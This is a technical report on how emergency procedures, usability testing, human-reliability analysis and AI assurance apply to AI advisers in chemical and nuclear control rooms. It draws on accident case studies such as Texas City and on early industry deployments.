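# Emergency procedures, usability testing and human-reliability analysis for AI-assisted process control

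## How operators, procedures and AI advisers share the work in an emergency

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations run under automatic control most of the time, while a small crew supervises from a control room. When a pump fails or a reaction drifts outside the range the automation can handle, the crew has to work out what has gone wrong and bring the plant to a safe state, sometimes within minutes. Crews have long relied on alarms, written procedures and training to do this. Some companies are now adding an AI adviser, which is software that uses machine learning or a language model to give operators predictions, diagnoses or recommended actions but does not act on the plant.

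Three established disciplines address whether people can cope in an emergency. Procedure writers set out the steps, usability testers watch people use the equipment, and human-reliability analysts estimate how often a crew will fail. A newer field, AI assurance, examines the software. How the four fit together depends on the roles of the operator and the AI in the plant's defences.

### The layers of protection

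Automatic control keeps the process at its normal operating point. A controller compares a measurement, such as the level in a tank, with the desired value and moves a valve to reduce the difference. In large plants, software coordinates many such loops and steers them toward the most profitable operation. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that every level of this hierarchy assumes that the process is still within the conditions its designers planned for. Regulators therefore give ordinary control little safety credit, meaning the reduction in risk that a safety analysis may claim for a device or an action. Under *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) on assessing major-hazard sites, a plant may not claim a dangerous failure rate for its control system below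 one per 100,000 hours. The analyst counts such a failure as a possible start of an accident and does not count the control system as protection against one.

An alarm draws the operator's attention to a measurement that has crossed a set limit and needs a response. In a serious upset, one fault disturbs many measurements and can cause an alarm flood, where alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. As an example threshold, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) says a flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

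An alarm protects the plant only if the operator acts on it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore treats the sensor, the annunciator, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses as one safety function. HSE typically assumes that the human part fails once in every ten demands. It accepts a claim of one in a hundred at best, and only where the site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

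Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, set further conditions for counting an operator as a protection layer. If an operator's mistake started the upset, analysts cannot rely on the same operator to correct it. An alarm generated by the control system generally cannot count as separate from it. They also want the response finished within half the time the process takes to become dangerous, with more than five minutes to troubleshoot from the control room, or more than ten if somebody has to go out into the plant.

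If the operator does not succeed, a safety instrumented system takes over. Its independent sensors, logic and valves automatically shut equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit, which is called a trip. HSE wants this system to be sufficiently independent of ordinary control because if a shared sensor or power supply failed, it could disable both. A physical relief device, such as a spring-loaded valve or a thin metal disc that bursts under pressure, backs up the trip by venting the vessel. HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* lists failed utilities and excess chemical reaction among the causes of overpressure.

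One control failure per 100,000 hours is about one every 11 years. If operators handle nine in ten of these failures, the trip has to act about once in 110 years. If the trip fails once in a hundred demands, an illustrative figure, the relief device has to act about once in 11,000 years. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently.

An AI adviser only advises, so it works within the operator's layer of this stack rather than adding a new one. On HSE's figures, it could at best reduce the operator's failure rate from one in ten to one in a hundred. An adviser that always misled the operator would raise the rate by the same factor of ten, so that the operator failed every time.

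### Where AI can sit in the control loop

In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye, of the Halden research project on people and technology in Norway, describes the possible places for AI in plant operation. Bye defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and counts the human operators as part of it.

Bye starts with a single controller and the equipment it regulates, where AI can work. Bye cites a chemical-industry test in which a trained model perfectly controlled the level in a tank where a conventional controller could not. Such a use is defensible because the model has limited inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it for its intended use, and because a separate safety system covers the cases in which it fails. Bye then turns to that safety system, whose designers rely on diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal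 methods. Bye does not think the field is ready for AI there.

AI software can filter alarms before they reach the control-room screen, diagnose a fault, select a procedure or step through one, or recommend an action. It can also bypass the control room and act on the plant directly, with operators able to interrupt. Alhazmi tested a language model that acts without a person in the loop, and so is not an AI adviser. It kept a simulated chemical plant within its limits in all 39 episodes.

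Bye places maintenance, plant design, the study of past event reports and defence against cyber-attack outside the loop. Engineers who use AI for these tasks have time to check its output. But Bye warns that the tasks can have hidden links to operation. Poor maintenance can leave a weakness that surfaces later, and a tool that searches old event reports becomes part of the loop once somebody uses it to advise operators online.

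Engineers often describe how people and machines share work by levels of automation, which run from manual control to a machine that acts alone. In its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists five levels, from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 4 (full autonomy). An AI adviser belongs at Level 2, "collaboration", where algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety and a person vets and carries them out.

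The ladder understates the influence of an alarm filter. The filter ranks low because it takes no action and recommends none, but an operator cannot check an alarm that it has removed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer scheme with four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, and on this scheme an alarm filter counts as heavy automation of the first stage and none of the last. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by NRC staff of 123 works on dividing tasks between people and machines, also doubt that it is enough to assign each task entirely to one or the other. A computerised procedure, for instance, may gather and evaluate the readings but still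 need a person to oversee it.

The risk of using a system depends on what its output can affect, not on whether it is called AI. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a web page, explains that the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, following an executive order of September 2026, and that both terms cover the same technologies. A false sentence in a summary of old incident reports gives an engineer extra checking to do, but the same sentence on a control-room screen during an upset can send an operator to the wrong valve. HSE made a similar distinction for expert systems, an older technology. It said that they normally support operators, and that a site that wants an expert system or a learning system to control the process directly should treat the use as novel and assess its risks.

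### Narrow models and language models

Two advisers in the same place in the loop can need very different tests. A narrow trained model takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a number or one of a few labels. For example, it might predict a reactor's temperature five minutes ahead from eight sensors. Each sensor has a physical range, so testers can work through that range systematically. Bye adds that engineers can, to some extent, validate that such a model gives the same output for the same input, as they would with other deterministic software.

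A model that accepts only a limited range of inputs can still be wrong within that range. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, warns that neural networks can struggle with data even slightly different from their training data. Emergencies produce unfamiliar readings, and plants have few records of them to train on. A useful test of a narrow model therefore has to establish where the model becomes unreliable, as well as how accurate it is on familiar readings.

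Nobody can list all the text a language model might receive or produce, and it can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe how models used in process plants can invent component names and propose actions that are infeasible or disregard the limits of valves and other actuators. They therefore let the model propose actions but not execute them. A separate validator checks each proposal against a description or simulation of the plant, and an engineered fallback takes over if the proposals keep failing.

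Alhazmi restricts the output further. The model must pick one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action from a fixed menu. This makes a language model's output more like a narrow model's and keeps invented valves out of it, but the model can still make a plausible wrong choice from the list.

Bye contrasts the 94% accuracy that AI engineers may quote with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. The gap is smaller than it looks for an AI adviser, because the operator it supports may fail one time in ten. But average accuracy on routine questions is a poor guide to accuracy in rare upsets, and the adviser may well fail on the same hard cases as the operator.

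### What each discipline is for

An emergency operating procedure is the written sequence of steps by which operators bring a plant to a safe state after a serious upset. It is written in advance, when there is time to debate the steps, so that an operator under stress does not have to invent a plan. Troubleshooting guides do a similar job for the minutes before an emergency. The guides Bridges and colleagues describe cover taking immediate action, deciding whether the alarm is real, finding and fixing the cause, and fixing or bypassing the problem. HSE relays industry guidance that the written response to a safety alarm should be "simple, obvious and invariant". An AI adviser that composes new advice for every event is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the response be invariant.

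In a usability test, representative users carry out realistic tasks on an interface while observers record where they hesitate, misread or fail. The test shows whether these people can find, understand and use what they need in the time they have, which accuracy figures don't measure. The National Academies describe a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers uncovered only in the field. They also want AI systems to make their limits plain to users, and want developers to seek users' feedback routinely, including after software updates.

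Human-reliability analysis identifies the human actions that matter in an accident. Its main product is the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person or crew fails a defined task in a defined situation. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method from 2022, divides an action into detection, understanding, decision, execution and coordination between teams. Analysts then weigh 20 conditions that affect the chance of failure, such as training and interface quality (called performance shaping factors in other methods), and separately assess whether the crew has enough time. The method's functions correspond to the places Bye identifies for AI. An alarm filter relates to detection, a proposed diagnosis to understanding and a recommended action to decision.

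AI assurance covers the tests, records and arguments that give grounds for believing an AI system behaves acceptably within known limits, and will continue to, in a stated use. Practical examples from Vyas and colleagues include fixing the model version and logging it with every decision, replaying a set of recorded faults at every update, and keeping a trace of each proposal with the validator's result. An engineer can do all of this without involving an operator, so an adviser can pass every check and still work poorly for the people who have to use it.

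### A reactor loses its cooling

All four questions arise in a single event. In an invented plant, a jacket of cooling water removes the heat from an exothermic reaction. HSE describes such reactions as particularly demanding because the loss of any one utility may start a runaway. A cooling-water valve sticks almost shut. The temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat faster. Alarms sound for temperature, then pressure, then downstream equipment, until the operator faces an alarm flood. The cooling pump still shows as running. HSE prefers a direct measurement of water flow to a signal that the pump has stopped, because the pump can keep running when the flow is lost. The operator has about ten minutes from the first alarm before the temperature reaches the trip setting and the safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down. An AI adviser displays a cause and a proposed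 action on the screen.

Ten minutes is little time for an operator to detect, diagnose and act. When the operator has less than 15 minutes, Bridges and colleagues do not accept expert judgement alone as support for the usual figure of one failure in ten. The site has to back it with a calculation or its own data, such as drill records. The adviser also takes time. In one of Alhazmi's simulated episodes, the model's action took effect about three minutes after the alarm, even though no person had to read or question it.

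What happens next depends on the advice and on what the operator does with it.

| Case | In the reactor |
|---|---|
| Right advice followed | The adviser names the stuck valve and recommends stopping the feed. The operator stops it, and the temperature levels off below the trip setting. |
| Right advice rejected | The operator suspects a faulty temperature sensor, ignores the advice and keeps feeding. The reactor trips. |
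| Wrong advice followed | The adviser blames a faulty sensor and recommends carrying on. The operator agrees, and the reactor trips. |
| Wrong advice rejected | The adviser blames the sensor, but the operator checks the water flow, finds it has collapsed and stops the feed with less time in hand. |
| No advice | The adviser shows nothing, or shows it too late. The operator works from the alarms and the procedure, perhaps after waiting. |

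Advice is wrong if it recommends a harmful action, even when its diagnosis is correct. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on language-model agents for chemical plants, warns that an agent may identify a fault correctly yet recommend something that hastens the trip. Suppose a reactor's stirrer has stopped, and the adviser correctly reports this and recommends restarting it. Restarting the stirrer may mix accumulated unreacted material all at once and release a surge of heat.

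In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the usual terms for how operators rely on automation. Misuse means over-relying on it, such as by following wrong advice without checking, and disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Bye distinguishes a user's trust from the system's trustworthiness, since people can trust software that is wrong or distrust software that is right. An operator who accepts all advice appears faultless while the adviser is right, so only wrong advice distinguishes that operator from one who checks.

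The adviser may go silent because its software has crashed, its network connection has failed, or its designers programmed it to withhold advice when readings leave the range it was built to handle. An operator who sees a plain notice that no advice is available can turn to the procedure at once. A blank panel may lead the operator to wait, which is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow or await automated advice instead of checking other evidence. The fifth case also differs from a control room that never had an adviser. Bye asks whether operators who mostly monitor and review will keep the skill to intervene. If they do not, data from crews who never had an adviser will overestimate how well crews perform when they have just lost one.

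## Evidence from operating plants

Plant records are the only evidence from real, unexpected emergencies. The best come from official accident investigations, which reconstruct what the instruments read, what the crew believed and what the crew did. In each of the three accidents below, the displays, the procedures or both misled the crew. None involved an AI adviser, but an adviser in the same control room would have drawn on the same instruments and records. There is much less evidence on the advisers now entering service, and most of it comes from the company that sells them.

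### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown and still needs cooling water. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

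An indicator light went out, and the crew concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open. Pressure was falling, as it would in a leak, while the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, was rising, as it would if there were too much water. The level was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank. The operators had learned in training to avoid overfilling the tank, so they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and roughly half the core melted.

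The plant had a procedure for a loss of cooling water, but each emergency procedure dealt with a particular event. The crew therefore had to diagnose the event before they could pick a procedure, and they misdiagnosed it.

The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer, had never systematically evaluated how well the control room would work in a serious accident. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, even on ordinary days.

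More than a year earlier, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had analysed this combination of rising level and falling pressure. The President's Commission found that the analysis reached the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC, but that nobody passed the warning on to the utilities that ran such plants.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required US plants to redo their accident analyses and rewrite their emergency procedures. The new procedures are symptom-based, so a crew can respond to readings such as pressure and temperature and protect the core before anyone has identified the fault. Plants also had to review the design of their control rooms and install a display that shows the most important safety readings together. An AI adviser that starts with a diagnosis partly undoes this reform because it can lead the crew to settle on a cause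 first.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire in the crude-oil distillation unit at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The disturbance spread to other units, and the crew struggled with it for about five hours. During that time, a valve at the outlet of one column stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. The crew kept feeding the column, which filled with liquid. Its relief valves opened and sent the liquid into the flare system, whose pipes normally carry waste gas to a flame. A drum that catches stray liquid overfilled, a corroded pipe leading out of it broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

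In the last 11 minutes the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about 25 times the rate at which IChemE says an alarm flood begins. If the operators had shared the alarms equally and spent only ten seconds on each, they would have needed 23 minutes. They missed that the column was filling with its outlet shut and that the drum was overfilling, which were the two most important facts. HSE's investigators found that there were too many alarms, that the alarms were poorly prioritised, and that the displays did not help the operators understand what was happening.

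The accident changed how industry designs alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* lists the investigation as a key incident report, alongside HSE's 1998 research on alarm systems. In 1999 an industry body, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), issued a guide called EEMUA 191. The American and international standards for process alarms are now aligned with it. A fourth edition, with new material on remote sites, came out in December 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

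An AI adviser that ranked the alarms might well have helped at Milford Haven. To find the cause, though, it would have had to detect that the signal showing the valve open was wrong. Otherwise, it would have attributed the problem to something else.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while almost nothing came out. The tower overflowed into the pipe at its top, and the weight of the liquid forced three relief valves open for six minutes. Liquid shot out of a tall stack open to the air and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), from the independent US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), compares what the operators saw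 with how full the tower really was.

| Time | Level on the display | Height implied by the display | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 99% | about 9 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The explosion came 16 minutes after the last of these readings. The level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, so it could not register anything higher. Its reading drifted down because the liquid around it was becoming less dense as it warmed. This made it more misleading than a dead instrument, because the operators expected the level to drop during a start-up.

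The backups failed too. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later, so it gave no new warning as the tower filled. A second, independent alarm never sounded, and the night crew did not notice. The sight glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years. Operators had reported the level instrument as faulty before the start-up, but supervisors postponed the repair until after it.

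At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving it. The second figure was false because the outlet valve was shut, but even someone who believed it could have worked out with simple arithmetic that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The CSB found that the operator's screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid going in.

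At 12:41 p.m. the rising liquid compressed the gas above it, and the pressure climbed. The crew had seen high pressure in earlier start-ups and attributed it to overheating at the bottom of the tower. They opened a vent, which lowered the pressure but also removed a clue to the real fault.

The written procedure required operators to hold the level at 50% of the instrument's range and leave the outlet valve on automatic control. They filled the tower to 99% and kept the valve shut. CSB investigators, who conducted 370 interviews and examined five years of computer records, found that this was normal practice. In 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including the fatal one, the liquid had risen beyond the instrument's range. The high-level alarm had gone off 65 times and the low-level alarm nine times.

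The operators did this because the tower could lose its flow to a furnace if the level fell too far, which might damage the furnace and would halt the start-up. The procedure did not deal with the large swings in level that made a loss of flow likely. It also did not cover a start-up that one shift began and another finished, and the incoming operator had little information beyond a one-line logbook entry. The operators had probably also been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

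The computer records showed that operators ran the tower too full, and the interviews revealed why. An investigator with only the records might have blamed carelessness and recommended stricter discipline, which would not have fixed the furnace problem.

CSB issued 26 recommendations. It asked BP to fit its distillation towers with several level indicators and automatic controls against overfilling, and to show on the control screens how much material was entering and leaving. It also asked BP to update its start-up procedures to reflect actual conditions, train operators on simulators and add a control-room operator during start-ups. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, lists all of these as closed with acceptable action. This means CSB was satisfied with BP's response, but it isn't evidence that the changes have reduced errors.

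In the one recommendation still open, CSB asks the US workplace-safety regulator to require a safety review before a company changes its staffing, organisation or budgets in ways that could affect process safety. Without that rule, a refinery that cut a control-room post because it had bought an AI adviser would not have to review the effect of the cut under the federal standard.

### Learning from a plant's own history

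Texas City also shows what can go wrong when an AI adviser learns from past operations. Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes* describes a planned tool called Alarm Guidance. The tool would search historical data for alarm patterns and the operator actions that returned the process to normal, then guide operators towards specific actions.

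At Texas City, the 18 start-ups before the accident all ended without an explosion, and managers considered none of them abnormal. Operators usually filled the tower beyond the instrument's range, and they had learned from these start-ups that doing so usually worked. A tool that learned from the same results could have recommended the same practice.

Eighteen start-ups without an explosion are weak evidence of safety. If each start-up had a 15% chance of an explosion, a run of 18 without one would still happen about one time in 20. Only one of the 19 start-ups kept the level within the instrument's range and the pressure within its alarm limits, so a designer who counted only such start-ups as successes would have almost nothing to learn from.

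The paperwork was also unreliable. A supervisor stopped technicians from finishing their alarm checks because the unit was starting up, then initialled the procedure to show that the checks were complete. A trainee, on a supervisor's instructions, signed off the steps on adequate staffing and on correcting unsafe conditions. An AI adviser that read those documents would have treated the alarms as tested and the unit as ready.

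### AI advisers now in use

Honeywell, a large supplier of industrial control systems, launched an AI adviser called Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026. It works within the company's existing control system and uses language models, together with a site's historical data and live readings, to warn operators of developing problems. Chevron and TotalEnergies were among the companies that piloted it. Honeywell (2026) reports that in the pilots the assistant made its predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have occurred.

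Honeywell (2025) had announced one of these pilots the previous November, at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. It began in the delayed coking unit, which heats the heaviest part of the oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell teams up with TotalEnergies for AI-powered refinery operations at Port Arthur* reports that the assistant predicted five potential issues there, and that operators could act on them an average of 12 minutes before the alarms. It also credits the pilot with significant reductions in downtime and flaring emissions.

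In the hypothetical reactor described earlier, the operator had 10 minutes between the first alarm and the automatic shutdown. A warning 5 to 10 minutes before that alarm would give the operator 15 to 20 minutes instead. It could also come before the flood of alarms, while the operator still had attention to spare.

However, the average lead time can be misleading. Five warnings with lead times of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 52 minutes also average 12 minutes, but four of them would be nearly useless. An operator needs to know how often the warning comes early enough to act on, which requires the full distribution of lead times.

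Honeywell's launch announcement gives no figures for false predictions, missed alarms or operator errors, so nobody outside the pilots can judge how accurate the assistant is. Suppose Honeywell reported five correct predictions at a unit. The assistant could also have made 45 false ones, in which case operators would soon learn to ignore it, or it could have missed 95 of the 100 alarms it should have warned about.

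The phrase "before alarm incidents would have happened" raises another difficulty. When an operator acts on a prediction and no alarm follows, the prediction may have been right and the action effective, or there may never have been a problem. The plant's records look the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a plant can run the adviser for a few months, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone, and count how many alarms follow. This silent trial measures only the software, because operators cannot follow or reject advice they do not see.

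The announcement quotes the president of Honeywell's process-automation business, who describes "tangible, real-world results", but it doesn't quote any operators. At Texas City it was operators who could explain why the written procedure did not work. Operators who use an AI adviser are likewise best placed to explain when its warnings come too late or send them to the wrong screen.

### Nuclear plants

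US nuclear plants have been more cautious and use AI mainly for documents, away from the plant's controls. A plant accumulates so many drawings, procedures, licensing papers and maintenance records that finding the right one takes time. Diablo Canyon in California, for example, has adopted a tool from Atomic Canyon that helps staff search these records. Some utilities also use machine learning to sort condition reports, in which staff record faults and other problems.

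This experience shows little about how an AI adviser would perform in an emergency, when operators have far less time to check an answer and the fault may also have affected the instruments they would check it against. Success with documents can show that a plant can manage the software, keep its data secure and train its staff, but it does not provide an error rate for operators under pressure.

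### Why field evidence is thin

No published investigation appears to identify an AI adviser's recommendation as a contributor to a process upset, but this is only weak evidence that the advice is safe. Honeywell's assistant went on general sale only in March 2026, and investigators usually look closely at events that have already caused harm. If bad advice led to a few hours of lost production, the plant might record the loss without mentioning the advice.

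Emergencies are also too rare for a single site to learn much from them. HSE's limit for ordinary control systems is equivalent to one dangerous failure every 11 years, so a site with 100 systems failing at that rate would have about nine failures a year. To show with 95% confidence that operators and their adviser fail less than one time in ten, the site would need them to handle 29 failures in a row correctly, which would take about three years. Showing that they fail less than one time in a hundred would take 299 in a row, or about 33 years, during which the vendor would have replaced the software many times.

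Near misses could fill some of the gap, since they are far more common than accidents. But when an operator notices that the AI's advice is wrong and ignores it, the process stays normal and nothing unusual appears in the plant's historical data. Even obvious near misses can go uninvestigated. Before the Texas City explosion, the stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and CSB found that neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner had investigated them. Some workers feared retaliation if they reported safety problems.

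Vendors and their customers choose what to publish and have an obvious interest in publishing successes. Plants that agree to a pilot may also have better instruments and more enthusiastic staff than those that buy the product later. Even if the published predictions are all genuine, they may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because researchers decide in advance when the advice will be wrong and count every response.

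### What a plant would have to log

Control systems already store readings, alarms and valve movements. A plant could learn much more from its own experience if it also recorded each piece of advice and what the operator did about it.

| Record | What to include | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | The exact words or number displayed, the time, and the software version | How often the advice is wrong |
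| Silence | Upsets in which the adviser showed nothing, and whether it had failed or withheld advice | How often it misses a problem |
| Inputs | The readings the adviser used, and any instruments that staff had reported as faulty | Whether the model or its data was at fault |
| Operator response | When the operator saw the advice, what else the operator checked, and what action followed | How often operators follow right and wrong advice, and how long they take |
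| Procedure | The procedure and step in use at the time | How often the advice conflicts with the written steps |
| Outcome | Whether the process recovered, an alarm sounded or the plant tripped | Whether the response worked |
| Later review | An engineer's judgement of whether the advice was right, and why | Which of the five cases in the reactor example the event belongs to |

The reviewing engineer should judge the advice before learning how the event ended. Otherwise the engineer may mistake good advice for an error because bad luck followed it, or accept bad advice as correct because it did no harm.

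The plant must then calculate separate rates for right and wrong advice. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Operators follow 940 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. They have followed wrong advice 60% of the time, and this is the rate that matters when the adviser fails in an emergency. The combined rate still looks excellent, because operators responded correctly in 960 of the 1,000 cases.

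Wrong advice has to occur fairly often before a plant can measure how well operators catch it. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the plant needs about 600 recommendations to collect 30 wrong ones. Most would come from routine disturbances, when operators have more time to check, so the result may overstate how well they would perform in an emergency. The plant should report results for routine disturbances and emergencies separately, even if it records almost no wrong recommendations in emergencies for years.

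Valve movements and the sequence of screens an operator opened are better evidence of how the operator responded to the AI's advice than a press of "accept" or "reject". A busy operator may press "accept" to clear the message and then do something else, or reject the advice and take the same action a minute later for a different reason. A short interview after the event can supply the reasons. Operators will speak more freely if managers agree beforehand not to use these records to discipline them.

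Someone also has to read the log. Texas City's managers had computer records of every deviation in the earlier start-ups, but CSB found that the plant's engineers and supervisors were unaware of them. With an AI adviser, the vendor and other plants running the same version also need to see the errors, because a software fault at one site is probably present at all of them.

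## Task analysis of emergency procedures with an AI adviser

Task analysis lets a plant look for problems before it switches the adviser on. Logs of how operators used its advice are available only after an event. The analyst breaks a job into steps and records what the operator has to notice, decide and do at each one, which instruments supply the information, how long the step takes and how the operator can tell that it worked. The analysis needs only the procedure, the screens and people who know the job. It can show where bad advice would do damage and how the procedure could limit that damage, but not how often crews would make errors. It also misses any failure the analyst does not think of.

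### How an emergency procedure is built

An emergency operating procedure starts with entry conditions, the readings or alarms that require a crew to open it. Nuclear operators memorize the few immediate actions that follow, such as confirming that the reactor has shut down. The crew then diagnoses the problem by answering a series of questions about instrument readings, and the answers determine which branch of the procedure it follows. At a hold point, the crew stops until a reading reaches a stated value or a supervisor agrees to go on. Exit conditions define when the crew may leave the procedure and which procedure to use next.

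Plants with Westinghouse reactors print many emergency procedure steps in two columns. The left column gives an action and the response the operator should see, and the right column gives the action to take if that response does not appear. An AI adviser's message such as "stop the feed" gives only the first action. Without the expected response, the operator has no quick way to tell that the advice has failed.

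### Procedures for events and for symptoms

An event-based procedure covers one kind of accident, such as a broken steam pipe. It is efficient when the crew has identified the accident correctly, because it leaves out irrelevant steps. A crew that has misdiagnosed the accident, as at Three Mile Island, will follow the wrong steps.

A symptom-based procedure directs the crew to protect safety functions, the few things that must keep working whatever has broken. In a nuclear plant, these include stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and keeping radioactive material inside. The crew compares readings with limits and restores any function that is failing. Owners of US boiling-water reactors write their emergency procedures this way, and NEI Magazine notes that these procedures are not limited to accidents that analysts have calculated in advance.

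This approach also has a weakness. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a US review of the reforms after Three Mile Island, raised the concern that quite different accidents can share symptoms. A response that suits one accident may be a poor choice for another.

Many plants therefore combine the two. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes how the Point Lepreau nuclear station in Canada does this. If the crew recognise the cause and have a procedure for it, they follow that procedure. Otherwise they work from a set of critical safety readings.

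Kang and Lee (2026), in *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs*, analysed the procedures of a Korean training simulator, which follow a Westinghouse design. Crews begin with a 22-step initial response, then move to a procedure for a specific accident or to one that restores a failing safety function. Of the 22 initial steps, 19 were tasks that appear in most of the procedures. A crew can therefore do most of the initial response before any person or software has diagnosed the accident. This is a good reason to introduce an adviser's diagnosis after the crew has protected the safety functions, when it can help them choose the most efficient recovery.

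### What US regulators require

The NRC's guidance on preparing emergency procedures, NUREG-0899, dates from 1982 and put the symptom-based approach into practice. It calls for each nuclear utility to have plant-specific technical guidelines, a writer's guide, a programme for checking and trying out the procedures, and operator training. It also recommends short, simple steps. A caution should come before the step it concerns and should not contain an action, which a hurried reader may miss if they skip the caution.

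A language model that composes advice during an emergency bypasses all of this unless the plant applies the writer's guide to the model's output too. The simplest way to do this is to have the model choose from sentences that procedure writers have already approved.

In US chemical plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals, operating procedures must meet paragraph (f) of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. Employers must provide clear written instructions for each phase of operation, including emergency shutdown and emergency operations. They must also set out the operating limits, the consequences of exceeding them and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. Workers must have ready access to the procedures. Paragraph (f) does not require symptom-based procedures or a trial with operators, so a plant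 can comply without testing its procedures with a crew under pressure.

Two of OSHA's requirements matter particularly for an AI adviser. The procedure must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and assign the shutdown to qualified operators. "Shut down when the adviser recommends it" would meet this requirement poorly because nobody could read the condition off an instrument. The employer must also certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate, but a vendor could update the adviser several times between certifications.

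### Procedures on a computer

Most nuclear operators still use paper procedures. The engineering standard IEEE 1786 sorts computer-based procedures into three types by how much they do, as described in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024). Type 1 displays the text, and may add links and mark the operator's place. Type 2 also uses live plant values and can work out whether a step's condition is met, but it cannot send commands to equipment. Type 3 contains controls and can carry out a sequence of steps automatically. The standard limits such sequences to steps that need little oversight and that operators have the procedures and training to perform by hand.

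An AI adviser has about the same authority as a Type 2 system, but its output is harder to check. When a Type 2 system reports that the water level is above 50%, the operator can repeat the comparison by looking at one gauge. An adviser that reports a stuck valve may have inferred this from dozens of readings, so the operator can't confirm the report from any single gauge.

Even the simple comparisons can mislead a crew. Fernandes and colleagues describe a simulator study of the AP1000, a recent reactor design, in which researchers made the computer-based procedure fail in several ways. The operators always checked its steps themselves but sometimes missed a wrong indication. An error may be harder to spot when it matches what the operator expects. When the system stopped tracking their place or shut down completely, some operators struggled to remember which step they had reached.

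Software that selects an emergency procedure also predates the current interest in AI. France's four N4 reactors, which started up in the late 1990s, have a system that selects procedures based on the state of the plant. Fernandes and colleagues cite a review from 2000 that found the system successful overall, although crews had trouble following its logic. In an incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in May 1998, operators wanted to take actions that the procedure did not call for, and working outside the system cost them time. But operators also showed signs of over-reliance, accepting the system's recommendations when in doubt.

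Researchers at Halden have tried a Type 3 procedure that adapts to small disturbances and pauses so that the operator can deal with them. It ran most of a routine procedure automatically. In the first trial, operators had a paper copy, and most checked the system against it at first, then put it aside once the system had performed as expected. In a later trial, operators learned the system as a group beforehand, and none of them used the paper. They liked the automation for long, routine sequences but tended to take back control in more critical ones.

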